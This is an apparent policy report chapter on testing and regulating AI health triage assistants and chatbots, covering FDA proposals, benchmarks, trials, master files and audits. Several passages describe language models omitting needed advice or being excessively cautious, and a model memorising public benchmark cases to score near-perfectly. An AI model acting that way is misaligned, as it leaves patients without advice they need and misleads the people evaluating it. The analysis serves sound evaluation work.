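The obvious harm is bad advice that a patient follows, called an error of commission. Leaving out something the patient needed is an error of omission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both, using 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and a list of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated the benefit or harm of each action, including the harm of not taking it.

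The researchers then scored the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the recommendations contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

The automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. So 24.6 percent is not the share of patients who would be severely harmed. Still, a rule that ignored omissions would overlook most of the severe errors in this study.

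It would also reward excessive caution. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on both kinds of harm, where zero means no harm. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission but 1.13 for omission, and all six models averaged at least 0.79 for omission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but an Opus model also did the scoring, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the general pattern. In the preregistered analysis, omission harm was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.2.

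Sending too many people to a doctor is also a harm. In the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the emergency responses. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) reports that it also sent roughly 65 percent of non-urgent cases to a doctor. In one case, its explanation described the danger of early respiratory failure, but its advice was not urgent enough. The rule should score what the model tells the patient to do, because a scorer who gave credit for mentioning the danger would have missed this failure.

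### What rate, and compared with what

An error limit can sound strict or lax depending on its denominator. If the triage assistant makes severe errors in 0.1 percent of conversations, it could miss ten of the day's 300 emergencies. A limit on missed emergencies should therefore be set as a share of emergencies.

The comparison matters even more. Suppose the assistant missed 30 of the day's 300 emergencies. With invented but plausible figures for the alternatives, it would look like this:

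| Alternative | Emergencies missed | The assistant, which misses 30, looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse telephone line | 6 | Five times worse |
| Patients searching the web and asking relatives | 90 | Three times better |
| Nobody does anything | 300 | Ten times better |

Wu and colleagues included a "do nothing" option in their study and found that it had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any model they evaluated. They argue that where specialists are scarce, anyone worried about AI advice should also ask what the alternative is.

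They are right to ask, but doing nothing is a very low standard. Even the system with severe errors in a quarter of cases does better than that. Doing nothing is also rarely the real alternative, since a patient who can't see a specialist still has the doctor who wrote the question.

The fairest comparison is with whatever the product replaces. If the hospitals plan to close their nurse line, the assistant has to match the nurses. If someone would otherwise search the web, the assistant should be compared with that. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests comparing the product with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as Innolitics reports. The median clinician is probably the easier standard, because a panel can catch an individual clinician's mistakes.

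### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's paper offers the most detailed scheme so far for deciding how much evidence a generative AI device needs. It covers the finished device and isn't policy. The FDA says the paper isn't meant to communicate what evidence it will expect in future submissions.

One axis is what the function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists four positions on it:

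| Position | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Gives information that directs action | A strong recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with no clinician involved |

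The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though both only provide information. The FDA may also rank functions higher if patients use them directly, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. For chatbots, it would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction.

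The triage assistant gives information that directs action, and a wrong answer can kill, so it belongs near the severe end of the second position. It would move to the fourth position if it called the ambulance itself. Its advice on poison ivy carries much less risk, but the product maker can't choose which symptoms a patient will type, so it should plan its tests around the most dangerous use.

### The competency assessment

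The FDA modelled its proposed assessment on medical training, in which doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency drew on recent studies arguing that generative AI is too broad and changeable for current device rules.

The exam part is called device benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would use those that fit its product:

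- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, and expressing uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
- **Generalisability:** reliable answers across repeated runs and rewordings, and similar performance for different groups of patients.
- **Agents:** planning safely and recognising errors in the tools they use.

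The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The judge of the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the maker and the model developer. Refusing too often would count as a failure to stay within scope.

The supervised practice part is called clinical confirmation, and it can take five forms, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

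1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the device on stored messages or records from real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs during real care, but its output has no effect on that care.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Patients receive care that involves the device, sometimes in a randomised trial, and researchers follow what happens to them.

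The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. But Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. Lenz notes that the FDA also does not discuss how makers should set the requirements behind their pass marks. For now, then, the scheme mostly prescribes a process and does not set the limit itself.

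The FDA also orders its tests on the assumption that a good result at one step is a reason to expect a good result at the next. Researchers have checked this for several steps, and a good result at one was often not followed by a good result at the next.

### From a benchmark score to a doctor's decision

The best-known health benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower. They also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

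An outcome rule should use the worst-case figure, since a patient with chest pain relies on a single conversation, which may go worse than the average. Even that figure measures only the model's reply, because benchmarks like this don't involve patients, who might ignore or misread the reply.

Wu and colleagues found that scores can depend on how a product is tested, even before any patient is involved. They tested some products by hand, the way a doctor would use them, and in every available comparison the scores were lower than in automated testing through the programming interface. The two rounds took place weeks apart, so updates may explain part of the difference, but the result is still a good reason to test the finished product.

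Wu and colleagues kept some benchmark cases private so that developers could not train on all of them. When they had two models memorise the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. A regulator could use the same comparison to catch a developer that trains its model on the public cases.

They also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians had conventional resources for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

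The conversations were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and physicians often left good suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. If they had included all of them, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it. So a benchmark score overstates what even doctors using a recent model will achieve.

### From a model alone to a patient using it

The gap was much wider for lay people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. One described a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever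 they would normally use at home.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| The models, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The models, at some point while talking to a participant | About 69% |
| Participants with a model, in their final answers | Below 34.5% |

Participants who used their own methods, mostly web searches or what they already knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had access to a model. Access to a model made no significant difference to the course of action people chose. Across all groups, only 43 percent of these choices were right.

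Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were relevant, and participants were not very good at picking out the right ones. When two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

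Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. Simulated patients, played by language models, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. A developer that replaces people with simulated patients before release may therefore miss the problem.

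The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting, and a person with real chest pain may describe it more carefully, or less. But the study gives a strong reason to test health chatbots with ordinary people, and a large developer could easily afford a study of this size. Testing doesn't always happen in time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes its researchers' test of ChatGPT Health as the first independent safety evaluation since the tool's launch. By the time of that evaluation, the tool had reached millions of users.

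### From better notes to healthier patients

Several of the FDA's forms of confirmation rely on clinicians who judge a case from its record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how reliable such judgements are. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patients, treated them, and later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

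The health workers changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also led health workers to drop malaria tests that turned out negative and to order unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

A reviewer who has only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask or write down. The model has the same limitation, so its advice can bring a plan closer to the notes without making the plan more suitable for the patient.

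Researchers at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, went further by studying an AI tool in patient visits. The tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of 39,849 visits, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who read the records. Later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, was a partner in the study.

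GPT-4.1 also graded the visits, and its grades showed that the tool cut treatment errors by 22 percent, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' grades. Anyone who adopts the FDA's idea of using a language model as a judge should check a sample of its grades against clinicians' grades.

In a later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The notes were again better with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times those in the group without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

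After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate pointed the other way, towards a benefit (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool may help a little, but probably not a lot. Penda already had high standards for a clinic network of its kind, so there may have been less to improve.

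In both countries, the clinicians were poor at filtering out bad advice. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In Kenya, a panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, but considered the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

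The trial found no harm from the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Death or hospitalisation occurred in about 0.4 percent of patients without the tool and 0.3 percent with it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size would take

n = 7.84 × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.001² ≈ 55,000 patients in each group

which fits the researchers' own estimate of more than 100,000 in total. Few companies could run such a trial for a general clinical tool. A product with a narrower purpose can measure something more common.

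### A test plan for the triage assistant

The FDA doesn't specify which tests a product like the triage assistant would need, so this plan is one reading of the scheme, adjusted for the evidence above. It assumes the assistant will replace a nurse line that receives 1,000 messages a day, 30 of them about emergencies.

| Step | What the company does | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | Tests the finished product on 1,000 new emergency scenarios and a set of ordinary ones | How real patients describe their symptoms |
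| Retrospective evaluation | Runs it on old messages from patients whose diagnosis is now known | What those patients would have answered to its questions |
| Shadow deployment with adjudication | Runs it behind the nurse line for five weeks, then has clinicians compare its advice with what happened to each patient | Whether patients would understand and follow the advice |
| User study | Gives scenarios to about 780 lay people, half with the assistant and half with their usual sources | How people behave when they are really ill |
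| Randomised trial | Sends some patients to the assistant and others to the nurses | Very rare and slow harms |

Suppose the benchmark's limit is 2 missed emergencies in 100. If the assistant misses no more than 12 of the 1,000 scenarios, the company can be 95 percent confident that the assistant meets the limit on cases like these. An assistant whose true miss rate is 1 in 100 would pass about four times out of five.

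The adjudicators need to know what happened to the patients, because the Nigerian study suggests that notes alone aren't enough. The user study departs from the FDA's list by using ordinary people instead of trained actors, because actors might describe symptoms too well. With about 390 people in each group, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct decisions from 43 to 53 percent.

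The randomised trial is the expensive part. Suppose 5 percent of the nurse line's emergency patients fail to reach emergency care in time, and the company wants to show that the assistant is no more than 2 percentage points worse. If the two are in fact equally good, the trial needs

n = 6.18 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470 emergencies in each group

The figure 6.18 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of success at one-sided 95 percent confidence. Because only 3 percent of patients have an emergency, the trial would need about 98,000 patients, or more than three months of messages. The company could cut this to about 15,000 by enrolling only patients who report a warning sign such as chest pain, if one in five of them has an emergency. Nurses should phone back any patient with a warning sign whom the assistant advises to stay at home, but the trial should still count that advice as a miss.

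Testing could stop after the shadow deployment for a product that only helps patients book appointments. The triage assistant should continue to a randomised comparison, because it replaces nurses, and patients act on its advice alone. A clause for such products could read: "Before general release, the product maker shall show in a randomised comparison with the service it replaces that the share of emergency patients who fail to reach emergency care in time is no more than 2 percentage points higher. The share of other patients sent to hospital shall rise by no more than 3 percentage points. A refusal to answer counts as advice to stay at home."

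For a general chatbot, the model developer would be responsible for both the benchmark and the user study. The three models in the Oxford study might have met a standard of "no worse than a web search" for choosing a course of action, but they would have failed it for recognising the condition. A drafter should therefore specify which decision the study must measure.

### Harms that build up slowly

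None of these tests would detect a harm that takes months to develop. Suppose a woman who worries about her heart asks a chatbot about the same harmless flutter every night. Each reply is accurate and kind, and would pass a benchmark. After half a year she can't sleep without asking, and she has stopped talking to her sister about it.

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) lists several such harms, including dependence that displaces human relationships and the gradual reinforcement of distorted beliefs. It argues that developers concentrate on suicide and self-harm because those cases are visible and lead to lawsuits. It also argues that companies have a conflict of interest, because they profit when people keep talking, while good psychological support sometimes requires a reply the user doesn't enjoy.

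Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on such tools could erode clinicians' skills. During the earlier Penda study, however, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool, at least in the short term.

Time is the main obstacle to measuring slow harms before release. If 2 in 100 regular users became dependent within a year, a four-week trial of 1,000 people would produce one or two cases if they arose at a constant rate, and probably none if dependence takes months to develop. A year-long trial could detect the harm, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

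A workable compromise is to require developers to study people who use their current model and report the results before releasing the next one. The developer would follow a random sample of regular users for a year, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot rarely or not at all. People who are already lonely may use chatbots more, so a better design would randomly offer some users a version with limits on repeated reassurance. The results would apply to the new model only as far as it resembles the old one.

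### Alignment plausibility as a substitute for outcome data

Williams and colleagues instead propose alignment plausibility, a structured argument that an AI product's values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe and positive results. It is the equivalent of what regulators call biological plausibility, the explanation a company usually gives of the biology that should make a medical product work when it seeks approval.

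The argument has three parts. First, the developer would write down the values the product should follow, based on clinical ethics and specific enough to guide a reply. For example, the product should gently challenge a distorted belief rather than simply agree with it. Second, the developer would show that training instilled those values. Third, the developer would show that someone monitors the product for drift and slow harm, much as a supervisor monitors a therapist. The claim would cover a finished product with a defined use and group of patients.

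They present this as a way to meet demands regulators are starting to make. They report that Australia's medical device regulator has told developers of general-purpose models either to prevent people from seeking health support through their products or to show that the products are safe for that use.

The proposal has merit because it puts values in writing, which lets clinicians object to them. It also deals with harms that develop slowly, for which a developer will have little or no outcome data at release.

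It is too weak, though, to replace outcome data. Biological plausibility has never been enough to show that a treatment works. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were linked to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

The argument would be even weaker for an AI product because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, the science of alignment is much less mature than physiology. They warn that developers often use one model to judge another during training, so the judging model may pass on habits that the written values were supposed to remove. Yet they would leave the choice of metrics largely to the developer, which repeats the problem with "appropriate levels" in the Parliament's draft.

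They do ask for evidence from before and after release, but only evidence that the product follows its stated values, which it could do without helping anyone. Mateen also worked on the Kenyan trial, where better treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' health.

Alignment plausibility is best used as a supplement, for harms that no affordable trial can measure before release. A company can run a trial for missed emergencies, so a good argument shouldn't exempt it from doing so. A regulator could provisionally accept an argument that a model's design will prevent dependence, if the developer states beforehand what would prove the argument wrong. A clause could read: "The developer shall name each slow harm that it expects its design to prevent, the measure it will use, and the result after 12 months that would show the design has failed. If that result occurs, the developer shall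 change or withdraw the affected function."

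## Submitting and checking the evidence

A regulator can act on test results only if it receives them and has some way to check them. For the triage assistant, two companies hold the evidence. The product maker can submit its own evidence, but the model developer has no device to submit and may not want the product maker to read its trade secrets. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether developers could send their evidence directly to the agency in a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File.

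### How master files work

Suppliers of device parts already use master files. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a master file as "a reference source that a person submits to FDA", which may cover a facility, process, method or component. Speaking to MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the new idea to a drug capsule. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to share its recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

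The procedure in FDA's *Device Master Files* has four steps:

1. The supplier sends its file to the FDA, which replies with a reference number.
2. The supplier writes a letter of authorisation that names the file and the customer's device, and gives it to the customer. It can add restrictions.
3. The customer puts the letter in its own submission.
4. The FDA reads the file as part of reviewing that submission, and may inspect the supplier's premises.

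A reference number shows only that the FDA has received the file. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) explains that the agency ordinarily reads a drug master file only when it reviews an application that refers to it. If the FDA treats model files the same way, a developer could advertise that it has a file with the agency even if no reviewer has opened it.

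Some files might stay unread for a long time. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA chooses not to expect a premarket application for some low-risk devices, so no submission would refer to the file. Submissions for generative devices are also rare. The health department counts no authorised generative devices, although Innolitics describes one borderline case, a tool from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The tool uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions.

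Two of the existing terms would help the triage company. Once the FDA has relied on a file and approved the customer's application, the supplier can't withdraw its authorisation. The FDA also tells suppliers to notify customers before they change a product, which is more than most model developers promise today. But the first term protects only the company's access to the file, so the developer could still retire the model.

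The main weakness is that the FDA sets no specific content requirements for a master file. A file must be substantive and contain something that could reasonably count as confidential, but the supplier decides what else to include. A developer that publishes everything about its model would have nothing confidential to file, but it wouldn't need a master file because product makers could cite what it had published.

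Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington, but developers may not have to wait for it. Lenz thinks the FDA's premarket ideas fit within existing processes, and Innolitics reports that as early as 2024 the agency suggested the master file programme for a model inside someone else's device. The harder problem is that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as the FDA acknowledges in the paper.

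### The proposed file and the AI Act's file

Hall Render lists what the FDA thinks a model's file could contain. Most of it is missing from the AI Act's Annex XII.

| Information | Proposed US master file | EU file for product makers (Annex XII) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes, with the number of parameters |
| Origin of the training data | Yes | Yes, with the type of data and how the developer curated it |
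| Supported uses | Yes | Yes, as intended tasks and acceptable use policies |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Yes | Not listed |
| Results on health benchmarks | Yes | Not listed |
| Results by patient group | Yes | Not listed |
| Safety guardrails | Yes | Not listed |
| Commitments about updates | Yes | Not listed, though the developer must keep the file current |
| Availability of audit logs | Yes | Not listed |
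| Input size, licence and technical needs for integration | Not on the list | Yes |
| Who reads it | The FDA | The product maker |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, except for most open-source models |

The American file would contain more of what matters to patients, but the product maker couldn't read it. The product maker does get the European file, which could leave out every known medical failure. Hospitals get neither file. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to answer a product maker's requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, so a triage company in Europe should ask for failure modes and health results in writing.

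A drafter could combine the two by giving the product maker the failure modes, health results, results by patient group and update commitments, which it needs to design its filter and choose its test cases. Only the regulator would see details of the architecture and training data that a competitor could copy.

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The product maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective, because nobody can work out from a model's architecture whether it will recognise a heart attack. A capsule is different, since its recipe largely determines how it dissolves. A model developer also does not know the context of deployment or the competence of the intended users, both of which a regulator must consider according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2024), which examines how FDA-style oversight could apply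 to foundation models.

The test results would be the most valuable part of the file, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a long file that is mostly about the model's architecture.

### Auditing the company, the model and the application

A master file contains what the developer chose to write, so somebody has to check it. In 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing language models at three levels: the company that develops the model, the model before release, and the applications built on it. Each audit can catch problems that the others would miss:

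| Audit | What the auditor does | A problem that only this audit is likely to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Reads internal records and interviews staff | A manager removed a failed chest pain test from the file |
| Model | Tests the bare model, with access to more than the public interface | The model does much worse in Portuguese, a language the triage company hasn't tested |
| Application | Tests the finished assistant and examines real conversations | The product maker's filter deletes the words "call an ambulance" |

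The company audit is the one most likely to turn into a review of paperwork. An auditor who only reads policies will learn that the developer has a committee for release decisions, but not whether the committee has ever stopped a release. It's more useful to pick ten test results from the file at random and ask for the original logs. If the developer can't produce them, the auditor has reason to doubt the other results too.

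Government institutes could do part of the model audit. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements. They know how to handle an unreleased model securely, and few health regulators do. But the institutes have focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a health regulator would have to supply the clinical cases and the clinicians to judge the model's answers.

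The FDA is also considering a role for independent bodies. Arnold & Porter reports that they might help with benchmarking, maintain the test sets, carry out parts of the competency assessment or provide expert judges. Hospitals already have some of what the application audit needs. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reports that the American College of Radiology told the FDA to build on existing registries and quality programmes and require validation at each site. That would suit a group of hospitals using the triage assistant, since only they know what happened to the patients, but it wouldn't help with a chatbot that people use at home.

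### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

A regulator that can't examine every model could certify developers and trust the models they release. The WHO suggested pre-certification programmes for model developers, and the FDA had already tried something similar with ordinary medical software.

The FDA launched its Software Precertification Pilot in 2017 and chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants. They included Apple, Roche, Samsung and the small non-profit Tidepool. The agency would appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that did well could then sell lower-risk software after a shorter review or no review, in return for reporting how the software performed in use.

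In 2019, the FDA started testing the new process against the ordinary one. The agency wanted to know whether it could learn as much about a product from an appraisal of the company plus a short review as from a normal submission.

The pilot ended in September 2022 with an FDA report that the approach was not practical under existing law. The pilot had attracted few suitable products, and the FDA could not require participants to supply information beyond what the statute already required. The agency concluded that a new approach to software would need legislation. The pilot therefore did not settle whether well-run companies make safer software, which a regulator would most want to know before adopting the idea for foundation models.

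Certifying a developer probably cannot replace testing its models. The same developer, with the same staff and procedures, could release one version that makes the triage assistant miss 1 emergency in 100 and then another that makes it miss 2. An appraisal of the company would give the same result both times. Certification makes more sense for things that stay the same from one model to the next, such as whether staff log every test and who has the power to stop a release. A certificate valid for two years could spare the developer from repeating the company audit for each new version, but each version would still need to be tested.

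### Selective results

The simplest way to cheat is to run many tests and submit the good ones. The previous section's pass mark for the triage assistant was no more than 12 misses in 1,000 emergency scenarios. An assistant that misses 2 in 100, which is right at the limit, has only about a 3.8 percent chance of passing. If the company runs the test 20 times on fresh scenarios and submits the best result, the chance rises to

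1 − 0.962^20 ≈ 54 percent

A company can submit misleading test results without intending to deceive anyone. Engineers test a product many times while they improve it, and the version that finally passes will often have passed by luck.

Requiring developers to register each test before running it, as drug companies register trials, would solve this. The FDA's idea that makers should set their methods and pass marks beforehand isn't enough, because a company could run the planned test 20 times and submit only the best result. A clause could read: "Before beginning any test that it may submit as evidence, the developer shall register the test. The developer shall submit the results of all registered tests. A result from an unregistered test shall not count towards a pass mark." Development tests would stay private, but the final test would count whether the product passed or failed.

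A developer can also choose an easy benchmark. Innolitics notes that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across submissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know a lot about testing these models, but they shouldn't choose the cases in a benchmark that will be used to evaluate their own models.

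### Leaked test cases

A shared test is more likely to leak into training data. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with saturation (scores so high that they no longer separate good models from better ones) and cases that don't represent real patients.

Suppose the assistant misses 3 percent of emergencies it was not trained on, but half of the test cases were in its model's training data and it gets all of those right. Its measured miss rate will be 1.5 percent, below the 2 percent limit. A few leaked cases would distort the rate less, but nobody outside the developer can easily count them.

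The usual remedy is for an independent body to keep the cases secret, but this works only once if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer then receives every case and may store it with other users' messages. The contract should therefore forbid the developer to keep or read the test traffic, or the tester should run the model on computers the developer can't access. It would also be prudent to replace some of the cases after each round. The tester could then compare scores on old and new cases, as Wu and colleagues did with public and private ones, provided the two sets are equally hard.

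### Auditors that depend on the companies they audit

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming, and staff hid the evidence. EU device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

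A regulator can remove the auditor's financial motive, which surprise visits leave in place. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else recheck a sample of readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

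A health regulator could copy all of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would pick the auditor, and a second team would repeat perhaps one test in 20. A judgement about medical advice is harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney, so the second team should work from the model's original answers without seeing the first team's scores. There may be few auditors to choose from at first, and many qualified people will have worked for a large developer.

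### Files that hospitals cannot read

A hospital that buys the triage assistant has no right to read the developer's master file. If the FDA finds a problem in that confidential file, even the product maker may learn only that its submission has a problem.

US law already limits this secrecy for the riskiest devices. Rules in the eCFR require the FDA to publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision on a premarket approval application. Disclosure rules also apply to information a company includes by reference to a master file, though trade secrets stay protected. Most AI devices reach the market by other routes, which require less disclosure.

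The FDA already has a format for a fuller public summary. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model, and shows how one could fit into a device's public summary. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, wants labels to explain the AI's role in language lay people can understand.

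A clause for the developer's half could read: "For each master file, the developer shall publish the health uses it has tested, the rate of severe errors in each, the patient groups for which it has no figure, and every known severe failure that it has not fixed." Publishing this information would not help a competitor build the model. It might embarrass the developer, but that is a poor reason to keep the information secret.

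### Regulators' capacity to review

Regulatory staff must review all this evidence. The FDA and device makers have agreed on goals for shortening the average time to a decision, provided the review programme receives the funding they assumed. In March 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, reports that the FDA has acknowledged it lacks the resources to expand postmarket surveillance significantly. That makes it risky to accept limited evidence before release on the promise of close monitoring afterwards.

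Master files could save reviewers' time. Suppose a reviewer needs 200 hours to examine the evidence on a model, and 30 product makers each build a device on it. If every submission included its own copy of the evidence and went to a different reviewer, the FDA would spend 6,000 hours. With one shared file, it would spend 200 hours on the evidence and perhaps 20 more per device checking that the evidence fits, or 800 in total. The saving shrinks if the developer releases a new version every three months, because each version needs another review.

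The FDA is also giving its reviewers AI tools. In May 2026 it launched a new version of its assistant, Elsa, and merged more than 40 applications and submission systems into one data platform, according to ExecutiveGov. Such tools can find a missing test in a long file much faster than a person. But a reviewer shouldn't use a tool built on the model under review or on another model from the same developer. She should also read the failed cases herself.

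Fees are the obvious way to pay for more staff. Device makers already pay the FDA for reviews, but a developer that files voluntarily has no application to pay for. A regulator could charge for each new version of a file, with a lower rate for small developers and universities. Regulators in smaller countries could rely on another regulator's review and spend their own time testing the model on local languages and diseases, which the foreign review probably did not cover.

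### The triage assistant's file

The complete file for the triage assistant would combine the developer's master file with the product maker's submission. The limits below come from the clauses and test plan in earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it | A reviewer should reject it if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tests used the version that patients will get | Version identifiers in the test logs and the finished product | Developer and product maker | Any identifier differs |
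| The developer knows the gaps in its training data | Sources, languages and patient groups, with known gaps | Developer, in the master file | It names a gap but has not tested the patients affected |
| The developer has disclosed the model's medical failures | Results of all registered health tests, with the failed cases | Developer, in the master file | A registered test is missing |
| The assistant misses no more than 2 emergencies in 100 | 1,000 new scenarios with 12 misses or fewer | Independent tester | The scenarios are rewordings of a few originals, or the developer has seen them |
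| The limit holds for each main patient group | Miss rates by age, sex and language | Independent tester | A group has fewer than 150 emergencies, too few to support the limit even with no misses |
| The same patient gets the same advice | 100 emergency cases, each run at least 60 times | Product maker | The settings differ from those in use |
| Staff can stop it safely | A timed halt at a busy hour | Product maker | Any patient in an open conversation received no emergency number |
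| The model will not change without warning | A signed promise of 12 months' notice before retirement | Developer | The promise applies only "where practicable" |
| Patients reach care as reliably as with the nurse line | A randomised comparison | Product maker and hospitals | The 2-point margin is exceeded, or refusals are left out |
| Somebody will notice new faults | A monitoring plan and agreements to report outcomes | Product maker and hospitals | The hospitals have not signed |

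A reviewer would learn most by reading the developer's and the product maker's evidence together. Suppose the developer's file lists as a known failure that the model can miss heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion, but only 3 of the product maker's 1,000 test scenarios include such a case. The assistant could miss all three and still pass. Neither company has seen the other's material, so the reviewer has to notice the problem herself, if she has time, before she can ask for 150 more such cases. If the developer had to send its list of severe failures directly to the product maker, the product maker could test those cases before submitting anything.

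## Deciding whether the duties should be mandatory

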